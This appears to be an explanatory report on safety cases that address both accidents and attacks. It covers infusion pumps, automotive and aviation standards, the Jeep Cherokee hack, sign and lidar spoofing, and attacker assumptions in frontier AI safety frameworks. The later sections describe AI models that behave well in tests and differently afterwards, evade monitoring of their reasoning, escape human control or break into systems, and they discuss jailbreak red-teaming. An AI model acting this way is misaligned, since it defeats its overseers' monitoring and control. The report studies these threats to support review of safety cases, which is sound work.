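Suppose a patient on the infusion pump suddenly gets worse and a nurse has to change the dose at once. Entering a password would take time, and the nurse might mistype it under pressure, but without one any visitor could change the dose. An unlocked stop button would solve only part of the problem, because some patients depend on a drug to keep up their blood pressure and could die if it stopped.

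Safety and security can also conflict over what a system should do when something fails. Slides by Sandia (2026), an American national laboratory, list "Fail-Safe vs. Fail-Secure" among the points where reactor safety and cybersecurity interact. For example, an electric door lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape a fire, while one that stays locked prevents a thief from getting in by cutting the power. Similarly, an automatic shutdown protects the people near a plant but gives an attacker who only wants to stop production an easy way to do so.

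Security measures can also slow a system down or make it harder to use. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that some measures from office computing cause delays that industrial controls can't tolerate. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), a British defence publication, describes how an attack on railway signalling systems can cause harm indirectly, because signallers adopt workarounds that add to their mental load and lead to errors. A cumbersome security measure could have the same effect without an attack.

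In their 2017 paper, Bloomfield and colleagues sort these conflicts by the level of threat and the seriousness of the safety problem. If only the threat is high, security can take priority, as long as the safety analysis shows that the restrictions are acceptably safe. If only the safety problem is serious, the operator can relax security, as long as the security analysis shows how other measures cover the threat in the meantime. If both are high, they consider the outcome very uncertain and suggest special arrangements, such as a manual override of the security policy.

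The pump falls into this last group in an emergency. Its safety case should record the decision in enough detail for a later reviewer to disagree with it. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

- Conflict: a nurse must be able to change the dose within five seconds; a visitor must not be able to change it.
- Options rejected: a password, because nurses in a trial took 14 seconds on average; no lock at all, because visitors are often alone with patients.
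- Decision: nurses unlock the pump with a badge. A button under a breakable seal unlocks it without a badge for two minutes and sounds an alarm at the nurses' station.
- Effect on the accident claim: in 400 timed trials, nurses wearing gloves unlocked the pump within five seconds every time, by badge or by button.
- Effect on the security claim: a visitor can still break the seal and change the dose. The claim now depends on a nurse reaching the bed within 30 seconds. The button gives no help to an intruder on the network.
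- Accepted by: the medical director and the head of security, who both signed.
- Reopen if: nurses take longer than 30 seconds to respond in a drill, or staff on any ward break more than three seals in a month.

The limit on seals is there because staff who find the badges annoying may start using the emergency button for routine changes, and then stop hurrying when they hear the alarm. The entry should also link to both claims it affects, so that anyone who later changes the button can find the security claim that depends on it.

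Some of these requirements have to be met by someone else. The *Cyber Security Advisory* describes an exercise in which analysts wrote requirements for software that tracks drone deliveries. One requirement was that the drone itself detect false GPS signals, but the makers of the tracking software couldn't provide that. The advisory recommends passing such requirements on, with the analysis behind them, because they can easily get lost. The pump's manufacturer likewise can't promise that a nurse will be near enough to hear the alarm, so it has to send that requirement to whoever runs the ward. The entry should name the person who accepted the requirement.

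## Using the automotive standards together

An infusion pump maker has to work out for itself which claims an attacker could defeat. Carmakers have more help, because different standards cover broken parts, inadequate designs and attacks, and each standard has a scope clause. A safety case can still wrongly cite a standard for a claim outside its scope, and some threats don't fit any of the scopes well.

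### Which standard supports which claim

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It applies to hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example when a failed chip makes the brake controller apply the brakes. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) divides these malfunctions into random hardware faults and systematic software failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard requires safety engineers to stay in contact with the cybersecurity team, but it has no method for showing that a car resists attack, so compliance supports only claims about accidents.

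A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers inadequate functions like this one and foreseeable misuse by drivers. Its scope clause excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so a claim about drivers who trick the car into sensing a hand on the wheel needs other support.

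ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, such as the trained model that finds pedestrians in camera images. It could support a claim that the training data included enough pedestrians at night. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 all remain difficult to apply consistently to complex AI systems that learn from data. Two carmakers could comply with the same standard in quite different ways, so a reviewer needs to see the argument as well as the certificate.

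ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. According to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), it applies to the electronic systems of series-production vehicles if their development or modification began after the standard was published in August 2021. It doesn't prescribe any particular technology, so a reader can't tell from compliance alone which protections a car has.

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) has legal force in the countries that apply it. A carmaker there needs approval both for how it manages cybersecurity and for each type of vehicle. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's web page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the requirements as mapping closely to ISO/SAE 21434. R155 covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and quads that can drive themselves at Level 3 or above. At Level 3, the vehicle does all the driving in some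 conditions, but a person must take over when asked.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who also worked on the aviation checksum report, led the writing of its first edition. The standard lists topics that the case has to address, including security, but sets no pass mark. Detailed security methods have to come from elsewhere.

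The table shows how the standards divide up claims about a car that brakes when it shouldn't.

| Standard | Current edition | Claim it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | A failed component or faulty program won't apply the brakes. | Attacks, and functions that are inadequate when working |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | A working camera won't mistake a shadow for a wall. | Broken parts and attacks |
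| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | The model that recognises walls had suitable training and tests. | Methods for showing that the car resists an attacker |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | First, 2021 | The maker found and dealt with the ways an intruder could apply the brakes. | Accidental faults, and systems outside the vehicle |
| UN Regulation 155 | 2021, with later supplements | An authority has approved the maker's handling of such attacks. | Accidental faults |
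| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The separate claims add up to an acceptable case for a driverless car. | Detailed security methods |

Writers should check a standard's edition before citing it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), for example, still refers to "ISO/PAS 21448", a 2019 document that the full standard replaced in 2022. ISO/SAE 21434 will probably stay as it is for some time. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The group responsible has decided not to change the scope, so systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers, will remain outside the standard. A safety case that relies on those servers to send only genuine updates needs other evidence that they will.

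Even R155 approval doesn't cover every likely attacker. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) identifies 107 risks, including 14 top risks. The group, in which EU governments coordinate on cybersecurity, found that the approval rules address many of the top risks but can't cover everything. Its main worry is a supplier that a foreign government has pressured into hiding malicious software in its products. The supplier already has access to the car and could use an ordinary update to bypass many of the required controls. The group recommends that governments be able to restrict or exclude such suppliers. The United States had already banned some connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, starting with 2027 models. A carmaker that cites R155 for a security claim should therefore state whether it counts its own suppliers as attackers.

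### One hazard rated as a fault and as an attack

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could normally avoid the harm. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D demanding the most rigour. If every rating is at least 1, the standard's table gives the same result as adding up the three numbers:

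S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A.

A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard on a busy motorway. The engineers choose S3 because a lorry may hit the car from behind, and C3 because the lorry driver has almost no time to react. The exposure is E4 because most cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on roads like this. The three numbers add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D.

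A weaker kind of unintended braking could come from a feature that some cars use to dry their brakes in the rain, which presses the pads lightly against the discs. If a fault triggered it on a dry road, the driver would hardly notice. On sheet ice with a heavy trailer, it might swing the car into oncoming traffic, which is again S3 and C3. But few drivers tow a heavy trailer over sheet ice, so the exposure is E1, the total is 7 and the hazard is only ASIL A. The standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D, but no figure for ASIL A.

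The lower rating makes sense for faults. If a million of these cars were each driven 300 hours a year, and one such fault occurred every 10 million driving hours, there would be 30 faults a year. If the cars spend 0.01% of their driving time towing on ice, a fault will coincide with those conditions about once every 330 years.

The same cars spend 30,000 hours a year towing on ice, and malicious software inside them could wait for one of those hours to trigger the braking. The reduction from D to A for rarity therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who controls such software. An attacker who could only trigger the braking in every car at one random moment would do much less damage, because on average about three of the million cars would be towing on ice. The threat model should specify whether the attacker can choose the moment.

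The controllability rating may also overstate how well drivers would cope. Engineers often base it on how drivers respond to one sudden fault, but an attacker can repeat the braking or wait until the car reaches a bend.

Raising the brake-drying function to ASIL D would be the wrong response. The additional rigour would make faults rarer and might remove some programming errors that an attacker could use, but the function would still act on a false command.

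Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the same event by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. In the standard's example scales, the safety impact follows the severity class, so S3 becomes "severe" no matter how rarely people tow on ice. The following scores are invented and use the feasibility scale described earlier. The first team to work out the attack might need six months, an expert, restricted documents and specialised equipment, for a total of 30 points and very low feasibility. Someone who copies the published attack might need a week, moderate skill and easy access, for a total of 5 points and high feasibility. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 out of 5 for the first team and 5 out of 5 for someone copying the attack.

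A safety case could record the two ratings like this:

- Hazard: the brake-drying function brakes on ice while the car is towing.
  - Accident claim: a fault is unlikely to cause this. Rated S3, E1, C3, so ASIL A.
    - Assumption: nobody chooses when the fault happens.
  - Security claim: a remote attacker who copies a published attack can't cause this.
    - Context: the attacker can wait for ice and a trailer. Impact severe, feasibility high, risk value 5 before any protection.
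    - Evidence needed: tests by people who try to send the function false commands.
  - Reopen both if: the function gains the power to brake harder.

Automotive security has no widely agreed equivalent of the ASIL, the single safety grade that tells a supplier how much rigour to apply. A specification on cybersecurity assurance levels was still a draft in July 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475 Road vehicles* (2026). Until it is final, a carmaker should state which tests it expects from a supplier.

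### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway. Greenberg described this in Wired's *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway* (2015). The researchers hadn't modified the car. They got in through its entertainment system over the mobile phone network and cut power to the wheels, slowing the car to a crawl in traffic. Later, in an empty car park, they disabled the brakes, and Greenberg ended up in a ditch. They could also turn the steering wheel, but only in reverse at low speed.

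Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, widely reported as the first car recall over a cybersecurity flaw. The company told the public that "no defect has been found". That may well have been true if "defect" means a malfunction in the ISO 26262 sense, because no part had worn out and the brakes were obeying commands that looked valid. A claim that the brakes respond correctly to every valid command would still have held after the demonstration, but it would not have shown that Greenberg was safe.

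The company also pointed out that the work had required extensive technical knowledge and long physical access to a vehicle. This was a fair description of Miller and Valasek's research, most of which they did on their own car. But anyone repeating the attack could have skipped much of that work. The company was rating how feasible the attack was the first time, when its customers needed to know how feasible it would be to repeat.

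Checks built into the car had limited what the researchers could do. For instance, the computer that turned the wheel for automatic parking ignored steering commands when the car was moving forwards at speed. In 2016, Miller and Valasek got around some of these checks, this time with a laptop plugged into the car, and turned the wheel at higher speeds. As with the Triton controllers, checks meant to prevent accidents stopped only some attacks.

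The US relied mostly on voluntary measures. Senators introduced a bill on car cybersecurity on the day the article appeared, but Congress never passed it, and in 2016 the road safety regulator issued non-binding guidance. UN members agreed R155 in 2020. The EU applied it to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. The Jeep hack was only part of the reason for these changes, since academics had demonstrated remote attacks on a car several years earlier, but it made the problem much harder for carmakers to dismiss.

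R155 also requires manufacturers to keep assessing risks, watch for new vulnerabilities and have a plan for incidents, even after they stop building a vehicle model. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN's working party on automated vehicles what should happen when a manufacturer goes out of business and can't meet these duties, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case that relies on the manufacturer to fix newly discovered flaws should therefore lapse if the manufacturer closes.

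### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. The binding one, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force, though headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) might suggest otherwise. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026. They have six months to respond, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, and it will not take effect if more than a fifth of them object.

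A second document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for countries such as the United States, Canada and China. Each has to decide whether to turn it into domestic law.

Both documents require a safety case. Manufacturers must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and regulators check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

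The rules deal with attacks mainly by reference to R155. Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* that the driving system has to be protected from cyber threats and that the manufacturer demonstrates this through R155. The regulation therefore requires a security claim, but the evidence for it is in a separate approval. This is a form of the linked cases that Johnson and Kelly recommend, and it saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice.

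The comparison with a careful driver may not extend to attacks. Simulations of ordinary journeys don't test it under attack, and R155 doesn't use the human driver as a benchmark. A reader who sees "at least as safe as a careful human driver" at the top of the safety case may assume that the claim holds under attack. The writer should either add "in the absence of an attack" or provide evidence that the claim does hold under attack.

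The arrangement is looser in countries that don't apply R155. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarised the draft template for Americans in six points, including the safety case and monitoring after sale. None of the six mentioned attacks, though this was only a summary. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, say that manufacturers must maintain cybersecurity controls throughout a vehicle's life and report cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. But a country without R155 will need another way to check those controls.

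Guidance on applying the rules may widen the duty to report. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require a report for any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit. The previous wording required one only if someone had compromised the unit. Reviewers would then learn of some attacks before they succeed.

Sandhu and colleagues also mention that self-driving vehicles must support remote termination, which lets someone shut down the driving system from a distance and keep it off until they authorise a restart. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty fleet, but an attacker could also use it to strand thousands of cars at rush hour, much as the inspection procedure at the chemical plant helped an attacker reach the controls. The safety case for this function therefore needs an accident claim that the shutdown works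 when the operator calls for it, and a security claim that nobody else can trigger it.

### Altered signs and false sensor signals

Somebody who puts stickers on a stop sign doesn't touch the car. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that a few black and white stickers could make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a test from a moving car, the classifier made this mistake in about 85% of video frames. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, so the study left open whether cars on sale had the same weakness.

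More recent evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular cars, but they didn't transfer well between cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent the system from reading it correctly even once as the car approaches. The same memory could help someone who puts up a false sign, because the system may retain it after a single detection.

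Attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, have become more practical. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid an obstacle from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96%. The braking-distance proof described earlier relies on a sensor error of at most 1 m, an assumption that fails when the lidar doesn't detect the obstacle at all.

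Carmakers hope that one sensor will catch another's errors. Cars can also broadcast their position and speed to each other up to ten times a second, and a receiving car can compare these messages with what its own sensors detect. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine a delay in checking the messages with an attack on the lidar or cameras, so that both sources fail together. They acknowledge that their scheme, which proves who sent a message, doesn't establish that the car will combine its sensor data reliably or behave safely afterwards.

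It's unclear which standard covers the stickers. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but it's debatable whether a sticker is one. ISO/SAE 21434 is about the car's electronic systems, and the attacker has altered only a road sign. R155 comes closer because its list of threats includes false messages and interference with sensors. A supplement in force since January 2024 improved its explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023). But a sticker isn't a message, and it doesn't interfere with a sensor in the usual sense, because the camera gives an accurate picture of the altered sign.

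Some people would give the problem to the security team. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counts deceptive images among the threats that cybersecurity for self-driving cars must address. This view fits the three questions for sorting claims, because the chain of events starts with someone who wants the car to misread the sign. The security team would also analyze the attack with a proper threat model, which tests on randomly damaged signs would lack.

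The argument for giving this problem to the perception team is that the stickers exploit a weakness the car already had. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* places uncertain perception and ambiguous sensor data under ISO 21448, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* does the same with rare situations unlike the training data. Snow, rust and graffiti also alter signs, with no attacker involved. The perception team also builds the likely remedies, such as a better model or a check against a map, which the security team usually can't build.

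A better approach is to split the claim in two but use the same remedy for both parts. The perception team can own an accident claim about signs with ordinary damage, and support it with photographs of real ones. The security team can own a claim about an attacker with, say, a colour printer, a week and a copy of the car's software, and hire people to attempt the attack. If both claims rely on the same map check, the safety case should link them, because an attacker who can also corrupt the map would defeat that check. One named person should sign for both claims. Otherwise each team may leave the sign to the other and cite a scope clause to justify doing so.

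### How aviation divides the work

Aviation engineers assess accidental failures under ARP4754 and ARP4761, and deliberate interference under a separate guideline, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe). DO-326A covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malicious software and forged data. Engineers take the severity of each failure from the safety assessment, then consider who could cause it and what would prevent them. They don't lower the severity because a failure is rare in normal service, so a hazard like the brake-drying one would keep its full severity.

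Since 2021, cars have had something similar in ISO/SAE 21434. The larger difference is who has to consider attackers. Under one European aviation rule, published on EUR-Lex, safety management should cover both risks from random events and flaws that people might exploit "with a malicious intent". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2022) gives airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and others duties regarding information security risks that could affect safety. The scheme therefore covers an attack on a maintenance company's records, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 covers only the vehicle.

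British military aviation goes further by specifying who is responsible. *Cyber Security for Airworthiness and Air Safety* requires the duty holders and managers responsible for air safety to ensure that cyber threats to it are identified and mitigated. It covers vulnerabilities introduced accidentally or deliberately. A carmaker could do the same without waiting for a new standard by having the person who signs the safety case also sign the security claims.

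Aviation also has borderline cases. The definition in DO-326A excludes physical attacks and jamming, in which an attacker drowns out a radio signal. Pilots near war zones have often encountered satellite navigation jamming in recent years. Because the security process doesn't cover even deliberate jamming, the safety case for an aircraft that depends on satellite navigation needs a separate claim about losing the signal. That claim must be tested against an attacker who chooses where and when the aircraft loses it.

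## Finding the attacker assumptions in frontier AI frameworks and laws

Carmakers can look up which standard covers attackers, but AI developers mostly write their own rules in frontier safety frameworks. A model's safety case may take its thresholds and safeguards from its developer's framework. The framework may describe the attacker in only a word or two, such as "novice actors" or "internal adversaries". A reviewer has to find those words and work out whom they cover before relying on a claim that depends on them.

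### Four questions to ask

Four questions bring out most of what a framework assumes about attackers:

- Who might steal the model's weights? A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing. A claim that refusals prevent harm therefore depends on nobody taking the weights. A list of controls such as encryption doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't specify whom the controls would stop.
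- Who might misuse the deployed model? The answer should cover the person's skill, money and persistence.
- Is the model itself a possible attacker? Developers usually discuss this under "misalignment" or "loss of control". Both headings can also cover honest mistakes, so the reviewer should look for a model that hides what it is doing or works around its safeguards.
- Who is expressly left out? A stated exclusion shows the reader which claim is missing.

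It helps to copy out the exact words that answer each question and to write "silent" where there are none. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows the company well tends to fill gaps from memory.

The question about misuse is the easiest to answer wrongly. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and many of these mention a kind of person. A typical threshold is whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. "Novice" here describes the person's knowledge of biology, not their skill at getting past refusals. A novice in biology may be an expert at jailbreaks, or may copy one that an expert has published, so a threshold can't replace a threat model for the safeguards.

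### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI publishes two frameworks, which differ slightly in their attacker assumptions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. On its release, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the new framework applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

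The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. Severe harm in the older one means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer one includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the newer definition, so a safety case that cites "OpenAI's framework" should specify which one.

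To prevent theft, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls for any model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in improving AI itself. OpenAI designs its security practices to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a student to a foreign intelligence service, and it doesn't specify how much time or money they have. It lists practices such as limiting access to what each job requires, having several people approve critical changes, and commissioning outside audits. It also aligns its security with standards such as ISO 27001. Certification to such a standard is good evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but it is little help in judging which thieves the company could stop.

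OpenAI also requires its staff to keep detailed threat models for security, so it probably has a fuller internal description of the thief. Outside reviewers can't use that description, so a safety case that relies on it should either quote it or name someone independent who has read it.

The newer framework gives a little more detail about insiders but doesn't describe an outside thief. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors them for unusual activity. Under the same heading of insider threats, the framework lists running models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that by default limits what can leave it. The sandbox limits both a dishonest employee and a model that tries to send data out by itself. OpenAI doesn't explain the grouping, but it makes sense if the model counts as a kind of insider.

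OpenAI is more specific about misuse. In biology and chemistry, the High threshold concerns "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and OpenAI describes the danger as terrorism by non-state actors. The higher Critical threshold concerns experts who could use the model to develop a new kind of threat, or a model that could carry out the whole process without human help. The newer framework's cyber tiers add "small organizations" that could use a model to expand their attacks.

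The Preparedness Framework handles capability tests well. Testers try to elicit everything that the adversary in the threat model could, using the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better technique. This avoids the common benign assumption that users will get no more out of a model than testers did under ordinary conditions.

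OpenAI is vaguer about safeguards. It suggests measuring resistance to jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and recording their "success per resources". That is the right unit, but the framework doesn't specify the level of attacker resources a safeguard must withstand. OpenAI chooses a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, so the reviewer has to look for the figure in the documents on a particular release.

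Under "Trust-based Access", one of the suggested claims about misuse, OpenAI would argue that the people who get access to a model won't use it for severe harm. This claim relies on an assumption that the chosen people are benign rather than on resistance to misuse, which can be reasonable if the company has checked who they are. The assumption fails if a criminal steals a trusted customer's account, so the claim needs a second one about stolen accounts.

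### When the attacker is the model

OpenAI treats "a malicious user" and "a misaligned model" as separate ways for severe harm to happen, each with its own safeguards. This separation helps anyone labeling claims as accident or security claims, but the suggested evidence shows that the "misaligned model" heading covers both kinds.

To support the claim that the model consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones, OpenAI would cite large-scale use or realistic tests in which the model did what users wanted. This is good evidence about mistakes, but it does much less to rule out a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, so on this evidence the claim's label should be "accident".

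For the claim about oversight, by contrast, OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and check that the monitors catch it. This evidence can support a security claim because the agent or red-teamer is choosing actions to defeat the safeguard. The reviewer would still want to know whether the hostile agent was as capable as the model the monitors will watch.

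The same heading also includes a model that causes harm after "subversion by an adversary". In that case, a person uses the model to attack. The safeguards may be the same, because a sandbox limits a hijacked model as well as one that misbehaves without outside interference. But the threat models differ, because the person brings time, money and other tools that the model alone may not have.

In the newer framework, loss of control includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user. At the second of three tiers, the model can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. These tiers describe a model with an attacker's abilities. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for the part on AI improving itself, and says they may change substantially. A safety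 case can use these descriptions, but not as a settled test.

### Exclusions that don't look like exclusions

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks expressly excludes any attacker, but the Preparedness Framework leaves out some harms that attackers might want to cause. It handles political persuasion through other policies and puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category with lighter duties. A claim that a model is safe "under the Preparedness Framework" therefore doesn't cover somebody who wants to disrupt an election. The newer framework brings manipulation back as one of its four risks, but OpenAI is still developing a way to assess that risk and relies mostly on monitoring after release.

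OpenAI also makes a conditional exclusion: if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own. The reasoning is that an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains less from OpenAI's model. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Those conditions are sensible, but a rival's release could still weaken a security claim about OpenAI's model even if the model hasn't changed. The safety case should list such a release among the events that trigger a review of the claim.

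### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, newspapers and trade sites reported that OpenAI was replacing its main safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described an ongoing rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework and build on it. It cited an unreleased model's break-in at another company in July and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

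The second reason exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which has no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level, and set out the stronger safeguards it required.

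No new version of the framework had appeared by early December. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the old structure, including a preparedness assessment and the same tracked categories. The second version is therefore still in force, alongside several related announcements.

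Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule is debatable. The company can argue that it specified the safeguards when it announced them, and it did pause a good deal of work in August. A critic can reply that an announcement about one model doesn't set a standard for the next. Either way, a safety case claiming that a model meets the framework's Critical standard has to cite the announcement and its date, and list the safeguards.

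The August announcement adds monitors for unauthorised access, data theft and "attempts to defeat safeguards", which is very close to the definition of an adversary. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models", and is investing in automated tests of its boundaries against simulated attacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running monitoring on the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The plan therefore omitted the attacker because of a capability estimate, and nobody had recorded this as an exclusion.

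In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how its protections change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to external use. The details below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so its behaviour matters more. Public release adds users who deliberately try to make the model do harm.

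The main attacker therefore changes from stage to stage. OpenAI's tests of a claim against a misbehaving model in a sealed environment don't establish that the claim holds against a hostile customer. A safety case that covers all three stages needs at least three threat models.

日本時事新聞 reports that after release, OpenAI also looks for users engaged in "distillation", the illicit copying of a model by training another on its answers. Distillation gives the copier some of what a weight thief wants without a break-in. RAND's scale doesn't cover it because the scale concerns theft of the weights, so an assessment of who might steal a model should cover copying too. OpenAI's investigators can combine information from several accounts, which matters because an attacker with fifty accounts could otherwise make fifty times as many attempts before anyone notices a pattern.

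### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic used to state its attacker assumptions more plainly than any other large developer. From 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy had a security standard, ASL-3, that listed the attackers it was meant to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. The list left out states that targeted Anthropic in particular. In May 2025, the month it first applied the standard to a model, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. Critics disliked the timing, but they could object only because Anthropic had written the exclusion down.

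That list no longer applies. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, moved away from fixed standards that the company had to reach before going further. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which it argues how large the remaining risks are. It made the change partly because it reasoned that a single company can't reach the highest levels of security without help from governments. Anthropic can now describe its attackers as they are at the time of each report, so a reader has to check whether the latest report has changed the policy's assumptions about them.

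The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends security at about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Because RAND's scale is published, readers can look up which attackers each level covers, but they won't learn that level 2 excludes insiders unless they do. Google DeepMind also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, which is weaker than a promise about its own models.

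Meta's February 2025 framework describes misusers by skill, for example people of low or moderate skill who want a known chemical or biological weapon. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promises to protect against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That limit depends on Meta's costs and doesn't mention an attacker, so no theft would clearly show that Meta had broken its promise. The 2025 framework didn't treat the model itself as a danger, but Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026 added loss of control as a risk.

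xAI's August 2025 framework claims security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. This is short and clear, and the reader can see at once that states are outside it. It would be stronger with a budget, since some non-state groups have more money than small countries. For misuse in biology and chemistry, xAI set a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 restricted requests. As with the office agent, such a rate needs a number of attempts beside it before it can support a security claim.

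This comparison includes none of the large Chinese companies, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It gives developers guidance on analysing each risk by the setting, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible, and it separates misuse and loss of control from accidents. That makes it a better starting point for labelling claims than most company frameworks. The table omits it because it is general guidance and doesn't commit any company to withstand a given attacker.

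The table gives the date of each version because developers revise these documents often. Reviewers should check for a newer version before relying on a row.

| Developer and version | Who might steal the weights? | Who might misuse the model? | Is the model a possible attacker? | Who is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | No fixed list as before; the argument belongs in the Risk Reports | People with basic technical training, and expert teams | Yes, as a possible saboteur | Depends on the current Risk Report. Until 2026, states that targeted the company |
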